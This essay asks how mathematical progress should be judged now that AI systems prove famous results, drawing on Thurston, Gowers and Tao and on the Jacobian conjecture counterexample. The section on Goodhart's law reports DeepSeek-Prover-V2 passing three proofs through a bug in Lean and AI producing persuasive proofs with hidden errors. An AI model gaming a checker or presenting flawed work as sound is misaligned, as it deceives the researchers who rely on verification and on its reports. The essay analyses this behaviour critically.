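In the early 1990s, physicists such as Edward Witten were offering mathematicians bold conjectures supported mainly by intuition, and some mathematicians had begun to copy the style. In *Theoretical mathematics* (1993), Arthur Jaffe, who later helped to found the Clay Mathematics Institute, and Frank Quinn warned against this. They compared a proof to a laboratory experiment, since a proof makes a claim reliable and the work of finding it often yields new insight as a by-product.

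Jaffe and Quinn worried mainly about credit, because mathematicians don't give it twice for the same result. If someone claims full credit for a theorem after only sketching a proof, whoever supplies the missing argument is seen as merely filling in details. Others then avoid the subject, and it becomes what Jaffe and Quinn call a "dead area". They wanted authors to label such claims as conjectures and leave a major share of the credit to whoever proves them. One of their examples was William Thurston's theorem that a large class of three-dimensional spaces has a geometric structure. They wrote that he had never fully published the proof and that many researchers had found the claim a roadblock.

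Thurston replied in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994). He began by asking how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, and thought it was a mistake to begin with how they prove theorems. He wrote that people new to computers might print out the first 10,000 primes and then find that they didn't really want the printout. In his view, the mathematicians who disliked the computer proof of the four-color theorem had little doubt that the theorem was true, but wanted to understand why.

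Thurston drew his evidence from his own career. As a graduate student he began working on foliations, which are ways of filling a space with thin layers, like the pages of a book. He quickly proved several dramatic theorems, including one that determines which spaces have a foliation. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising one another to avoid the subject because Thurston was "cleaning it out", and graduate students stopped studying it.

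Thurston believed that foliations still offered interesting questions. But his papers assumed background that few readers had, so newcomers found them hard to learn from. People also wanted to prove theorems of their own, and he was proving them first. In 1994 he thought that few mathematicians understood foliations as well as people had at the field's height, although the most important theorems were in print.

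Thurston did nearly the opposite with three-dimensional spaces. He wrote notes that explained how he thought about them, and sent new installments every couple of months to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. He was slow to publish theorems he could already prove, which left room for others to find their own proofs. The subject thrived, and Thurston concluded that mathematicians had needed to learn his ways of thinking more than they needed his proof. He also predicted that nobody would prove the general version of his theorem by extending the same proof. Grigori Perelman later proved it by a different method, Hamilton's Ricci flow, and settled the Poincaré conjecture in the process.

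The two episodes in Thurston's career are hard to compare, because the subjects were different and by the second he was famous enough for people to read his unfinished notes. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote his essay often forget that he was defending his own work. He and his critics also disagreed about whether his geometry theorem had held the subject back.

Yet they describe much the same mechanism. People left both Jaffe and Quinn's dead areas, which had too little proof, and foliations, which had plenty, partly because someone else had already taken the credit. An unreadable AI proof of a famous conjecture could drive people away too, because the credit for the theorem would be gone and the proof would be hard to learn from.

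In *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, Jaffe and Quinn agreed that Thurston had found real weaknesses in how mathematicians teach and communicate, but complained that he had steered the discussion away from honest labeling of research and the goal of recording proofs. Lean now provides a more reliable record than they could have expected in 1993, but Thurston's question of how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics is still open.

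### Problem solvers and theory builders

In *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, written around 2000, Gowers asks readers to compare two statements. One is that the point of solving problems is to understand mathematics better. The other is that the point of understanding mathematics is to become better at solving problems. Gowers expects most mathematicians to see some truth in both, but theory builders prefer the first and problem solvers such as Paul Erdős lean toward the second. Theory building was more fashionable at the time, and Gowers wrote the essay largely to defend combinatorics, which many of his colleagues regarded as a collection of unrelated puzzles.

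His defense is that a solved problem can teach a general principle that nobody states as a theorem. Suppose we join every pair of N points with a red or blue line. How large can N be before there must be ten points that are all joined to one another in the same color? Erdős had the idea of coloring the lines at random. Ten points have 45 lines between them, so the average number of single-colored groups of ten is

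(number of groups of ten) × 2 × (½)⁴⁵

For N = 100 the average is about 0.98. Because this is below 1, at least one coloring has no such group, so 100 points are not enough to force one. The argument proves that the coloring exists without finding it. Gowers says the argument is famous for teaching mathematicians to try a random choice, rather than for its difficulty or for settling a long-standing question. Once they tried this, some problems that had looked impossible became almost trivial.

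Gowers spent many months trying to improve the upper limit in this problem for large groups. He believed that no trick tailored to the problem would work, so a solution was almost bound to introduce a major new technique. In 2023 four mathematicians improved the limit, and they did need a new technique. Gowers's reasoning did not depend on who solved the problem, so if he was right, a machine would also have had to find a new technique, and people could then have looked for it in the proof.

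### From scarce proofs to abundant ones

Machines that solve famous problems have revived the argument. *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes two models of progress. In the *checklist model*, progress consists mainly of solving major problems that people listed fairly recently. In the *generative encounter model*, mathematics is open-ended, and its development depends partly on how people define their purposes, desires and experience.

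An index of solved problems fits the checklist model exactly. The generative encounter model is less useful for measuring progress, because it is much harder to say what evidence would show that mathematics had a bad year. It could still be the better description of what progress is. Gowers's problem solvers don't fit neatly into either model, because they also expected to learn something from a solution.

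Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, explains why a checklist of problems worked well for so long as a measure of progress. Mathematicians want to solve problems, but they also want to build theories, understand the world, train students and create things of lasting beauty. In the past, progress toward one of these goals usually brought progress toward the others. Someone who solved a hard problem might invent a technique that students then learned and other people applied elsewhere. Mathematicians could therefore use solved problems as a proxy for the other goals and leave those goals unstated.

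This worked while proofs were scarce, and journals, prizes and hiring rules developed on the assumption that proofs would stay scarce. In his October slides, Tao suggests that AI companies ended this scarcity in mathematics before other fields because proofs can be checked objectively, they require no laboratory, and there is a large, high-quality literature to train on. Proofs are becoming abundant, but explaining and absorbing them has not sped up to match. He calls the likely backlog "proof indigestion".

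Tao would regard a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. But a verified proof lacks no logical step, so it is clearer to say that the theorem is proved and people still have work to do on it. The Clay Mathematics Institute took roughly this position on the Riemann hypothesis.

### The case for counting every answer

Settling whether a statement is true adds to our knowledge, whoever or whatever finds the proof. People can also use a theorem without understanding why it holds. Thurston himself admits that they sometimes want a validated result only to quote and rely on.

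Understanding can come later, since a proof stays valid and people can study it for as long as they like. Etingof and Gerovitch, who think AI's success seriously harms the profession, still call it extremely exciting for the growth of mathematical knowledge.

Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, calls OpenAI's October papers atrociously written but says that some contain tremendous ideas. He writes that the papers made barely a dent in the main problems of the Langlands program, a large set of conjectures that connect number theory with symmetry. Even if they had solved all of those problems, he argues, saying that they had solved number theory would be as naive as saying that the periodic table solved chemistry. The comparison also supports the view that solving problems is progress, since the periodic table was certainly progress even though it did not finish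 chemistry.

A less friendly argument is that mathematicians have changed their standard for progress. For generations they gave some of their highest honors to people who solved famous problems. Then, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had solved Navier–Stokes. Three days later, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 Fields medalists, including himself, that describes problem solving as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. To an outsider, mathematicians could seem to have invented a new standard because AI had met the old one.

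### What the dates show

We can test this accusation by checking when mathematicians began to say such things.

| Year | Writer | What the writer said |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | Hilbert | A problem's value depends on what science gains from it |
| 1984 | Michael Atiyah | He never started with a goal "except the goal of understanding mathematics" |
| 1993 | Jaffe and Quinn | Proofs make claims reliable, and finding them often brings insight |
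| 1994 | Thurston | Success means helping people to think more clearly about mathematics |
| About 2000 | Gowers | Solving interesting problems is a good measure of progress in parts of graph theory |
| 2026 | Tao | Problem solving was a usable proxy until proofs became abundant |

The idea is older than the machines that solved these problems. Hilbert was writing decades before there were electronic computers, and Atiyah, whom Gowers quotes, was answering a question about how he chose what to work on. Thurston may also have been reacting to computers, since he used the four-color theorem as an example.

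Tao's interest in the question also predates modern AI. He cites his 2007 essay *What is good mathematics?*, which discussed how the goals of mathematics support one another. Corfield (2007), in *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, used Gowers's distinction to explain why Tao's taste differed from the prevailing taste on Corfield's own blog, which was mostly about very abstract theory. Tao's taste was apparently closer to the problem solvers', so it would be unfair to dismiss his view as a theory builder's old complaint.

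The dates don't clear mathematicians completely, because people may reward something other than what they say they value. According to *Navigating the AI crisis* (2026), research mathematicians let those who had taken the final step in solving a major open problem judge the importance of all the field's other goals. In 1994 Thurston criticized the emphasis on credit for theorems, but theorems were still the main measure of achievement when AI began to prove them.

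AI's success also changed what mathematicians chose to emphasize. More than a year in advance, Tao had planned an October lecture titled "Machine Assisted Proof", but he gave it as "Math 2.0" and wrote that recent events had changed it significantly.

Mathematicians therefore already had the goal of understanding before AI, but they rewarded theorems as long as theorems were good evidence of it. It is fair for them to change the rewards now, provided the new standard applies to people too. Tao's does, because he would not publish any result unless its authors could give a clear, expert-level talk on it. By contrast, Guo's proposal to subtract whatever AI can reproduce changes the standard with every new model. But Guo proposes it as a way to credit people, not to decide whether mathematics has advanced.

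### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture, disproved in July 2026, is a good test of whether understanding can follow an answer, because the answer came with almost no explanation. On 20 July, Levent Alpöge announced on X that the conjecture was false, in a post that Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes as very casual. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) report in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work that led to the counterexample. A check in Lean appeared the same day, and Ramos and colleagues independently verified the counterexample in another proof checker, Isabelle.

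The conjecture dates from 1939 and concerns rules that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The conjecture was that if such a rule never sends two neighboring inputs to the same output, and so can be undone near every point, then it can be undone everywhere. We can test the condition near each point with the Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the rule stretches or shrinks small volumes and must never be zero.

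The counterexample turns x, y and z into three new numbers. If we write u for 1 + xy, they are

- u³z + y²u(3u + 1)
- y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(3u + 1)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, so the rule meets the condition. But it sends three different inputs, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same output, (−1/4, 0, 0). Nobody can undo it there, because that output could have come from any of the three inputs.

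A patient student can check the counterexample by hand and still not understand why it works. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, Tao estimates how unlikely the counterexample looks. The determinant could have been a polynomial of degree 18, in which case 1,329 of its coefficients had to cancel. A polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so the map's three polynomials have only 360 in total.

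Tao published this post on 21 July, a day after the announcement. Other people had already found a geometric explanation, and he rewrote it using as little specialized mathematics as he could. The explanation starts with multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. The product is a cubic, which usually has three different linear factors. Any of the three could have been the original linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same cubic.

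However, as long as the two polynomials share no root and we fix their scale, a small change to the pair always changes the product, because we can keep track of which root came from which polynomial. Multiplication can therefore be undone locally but not globally, which is what a counterexample requires.

In Tao's coordinates, the three inputs above are the three ways to factor a single cubic, s²t − t³/4.

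| Input | Linear factor | Quadratic factor |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | t | s² − t²/4 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | s − t/2 | st + t²/2 |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −s − t/2 | −st + t²/2 |

One step still looks like luck. The two polynomials have five coefficients between them, and Tao imposes two conditions to leave three dimensions. One condition fixes the scale and keeps the polynomials from sharing a root. The other restricts their product to a three-dimensional slice of the possible cubics. The pairs that remain must form a space equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, or the rule can't be written in terms of x, y and z. Up to symmetry there are three kinds of slice, and only one gives such a space. Tao can confirm this by calculation but says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation.

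Understanding quickly followed the answer here, and AI helped with that too. Tao used a chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm several calculations. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions, though. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, uses simple properties to explain which products of x, y and z appear in the formulas, but it treats the coefficients as unexplained. Tao's construction produces those coefficients by calculation, so mathematicians can evidently disagree about what counts as an explanation.

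This was also an unusually favorable case. The counterexample fits on three lines, it settled a famous question, and many experts were eager to analyze it. Experts were just as eager to analyze the Riemann proof, but its 17 million lines made that much harder.

### Gaming a measure and meeting it

Tao attributes the proxy's failure to Goodhart's law, which he gives in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law covers two kinds of failure that need different remedies.

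Gaming a measure means getting it to record a success that wasn't achieved. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did this with the three proofs that relied on a bug in Lean. Giving a correct proof of a formal statement that doesn't match the original question would also be gaming. The remedy is to fix the checker in the first case and to read the formal statement more carefully in the second.

The Riemann hypothesis required a proof, and Alpöge and Claude supplied one. Nobody gamed the problem, so a better checker would make no difference. A verified proof is as good a measure as ever of whether a theorem is true, but it no longer shows whether anyone understands why. Manheim and Garrabrant's classification of Goodhart effects includes a causal kind that fits this case, in which two things go together because they have a common cause, and someone then finds a way to produce one without the other. Here the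 common cause was years of human work on a problem, which used to produce both a proof and people who understood it.

Tao gives two reasons why AI is especially likely to trigger Goodhart's law. Generative AI optimizes for output that looks satisfactory, and the industry rewards achievements that companies can quote and benchmark. The first reason explains persuasive proofs with hidden errors, such as the one about the vibrating string that First Proof's referees rejected. It does not explain a proof that Lean's kernel accepts but nobody learns from, because looking convincing does not help a proof pass Lean's check. The commercial reason applies to both cases, since companies that want publishable successes have an incentive to solve famous problems whether or not anyone learns from the solutions.

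The number of problems solved can also stop being a good proxy for understanding while understanding increases. Judging by djbinder's count, the top 100 problems are now being solved at least 70 times as fast as they were from 1992 to 2025. Even if mathematicians had understood every earlier solution, they would need to understand only about one in 70 of the new ones to keep understanding solutions at the old rate.

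In his slides, Tao makes the stronger claim that blindly optimizing for problem solving alone is now "actively harmful". That is true only if having so many answers keeps people from gaining understanding they would otherwise have gained. Foliations show how this might happen, and Noga Alon has already given up on Erdős problems because AI solves them. But hundreds of mathematicians came to hear Jack Thorne explain the Riemann proof. These are anecdotes, and better evidence would be a count of how many people enter and leave a field in the years after AI settles its main problems.

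### Whether understanding can be measured

If theorems no longer show that people understand mathematics, we need another way to tell whether they do. Thurston describes understanding as individual, internal, and hard even to be fully aware of. He lists seven ways to think about the derivative, including the slope of a tangent line, the speed at an instant, and the formal definition with limits. A student may have mastered one and not another, and a single score wouldn't show which.

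The *effects* of understanding are easier to measure. Gowers describes how a mathematician can reduce a proof to two or three main ideas and work out the details again from those. For example, he remembers Erdős's argument as an instruction to choose the coloring at random and do the obvious calculations. Researchers could give one group of graduate students a human explanation of a theorem and another group an AI explanation, then take both away. They could then count how many in each group can reconstruct the proof, or use its idea on a problem they have never seen. This would take a lot of people's time, but it is an ordinary kind of experiment.

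Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown videos, asks in *If math is more than proof* (2026) what should replace proofs as a proxy for progress. He proposes that new and compelling "motivated explanations" should earn academic credit similar to that for solving open problems. Someone would have to judge which explanations are compelling, and readers' impressions would be a poor guide.

Tao warns that a proof can be too polished. When people write proofs, the steps they found difficult usually show signs of effort, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, so readers know where to slow down. An AI system may remove these signs and leave a proof that is easy to read but hard to learn from. As a young man, Tao covered a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes and would probably have given it a terrible rating, but he came to understand how Bourgain thought by working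 through such papers.

A test of what readers can do afterwards is also less vulnerable to Goodhart's law, because an explainer who coached students to rebuild proofs and apply the ideas in them to unfamiliar problems would mostly be teaching them well.

### Whether AI could supply it

Sahai (2026), in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, reports that the AI systems he has worked with already produce beautiful new ideas, not just impressive calculations. Claude's use of theta lifts in the Riemann proof is a good example. He expects all mathematicians to find out what it is like to be unable to keep up.

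On 4 May 2026, before that year's most famous results, Jacob Tsimerman imagined an oracle that could settle any statement but could not make definitions. In his description, which *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes, mathematicians immediately ask the oracle a thousand questions, and a big part of the process of doing mathematics is gone. But Tsimerman thought an oracle without creativity was unlikely. If he is right, AI will build theories as well as solve problems, and anyone who defines progress as whatever AI can't yet do will have to change the definition again.

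Thurston's test would still apply in this case, because it measures progress by whether people come to understand mathematics better. An AI system would advance that understanding, just as a good lecturer does, if its explanation of the Riemann proof enabled number theorists to use the main idea elsewhere.

In *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, a draft vision for the Netherlands, Brune and van Erven (2026) say that a result gains value through its effect on mathematicians and society, so AI working in isolation can't create that value. This test is broader than Thurston's because a theorem that nobody understood could pass it, for instance by making encryption safer.

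People need time to absorb even excellent explanations, and AI can't do the learning for them. Litt believes that human understanding can deepen even as producing mathematics depends on it less, but he thinks that understanding could plausibly stall if universities don't adapt. If mathematicians decide now what an AI explanation must enable its readers to do, they could at least avoid another accusation of changing the standard after AI has met it.
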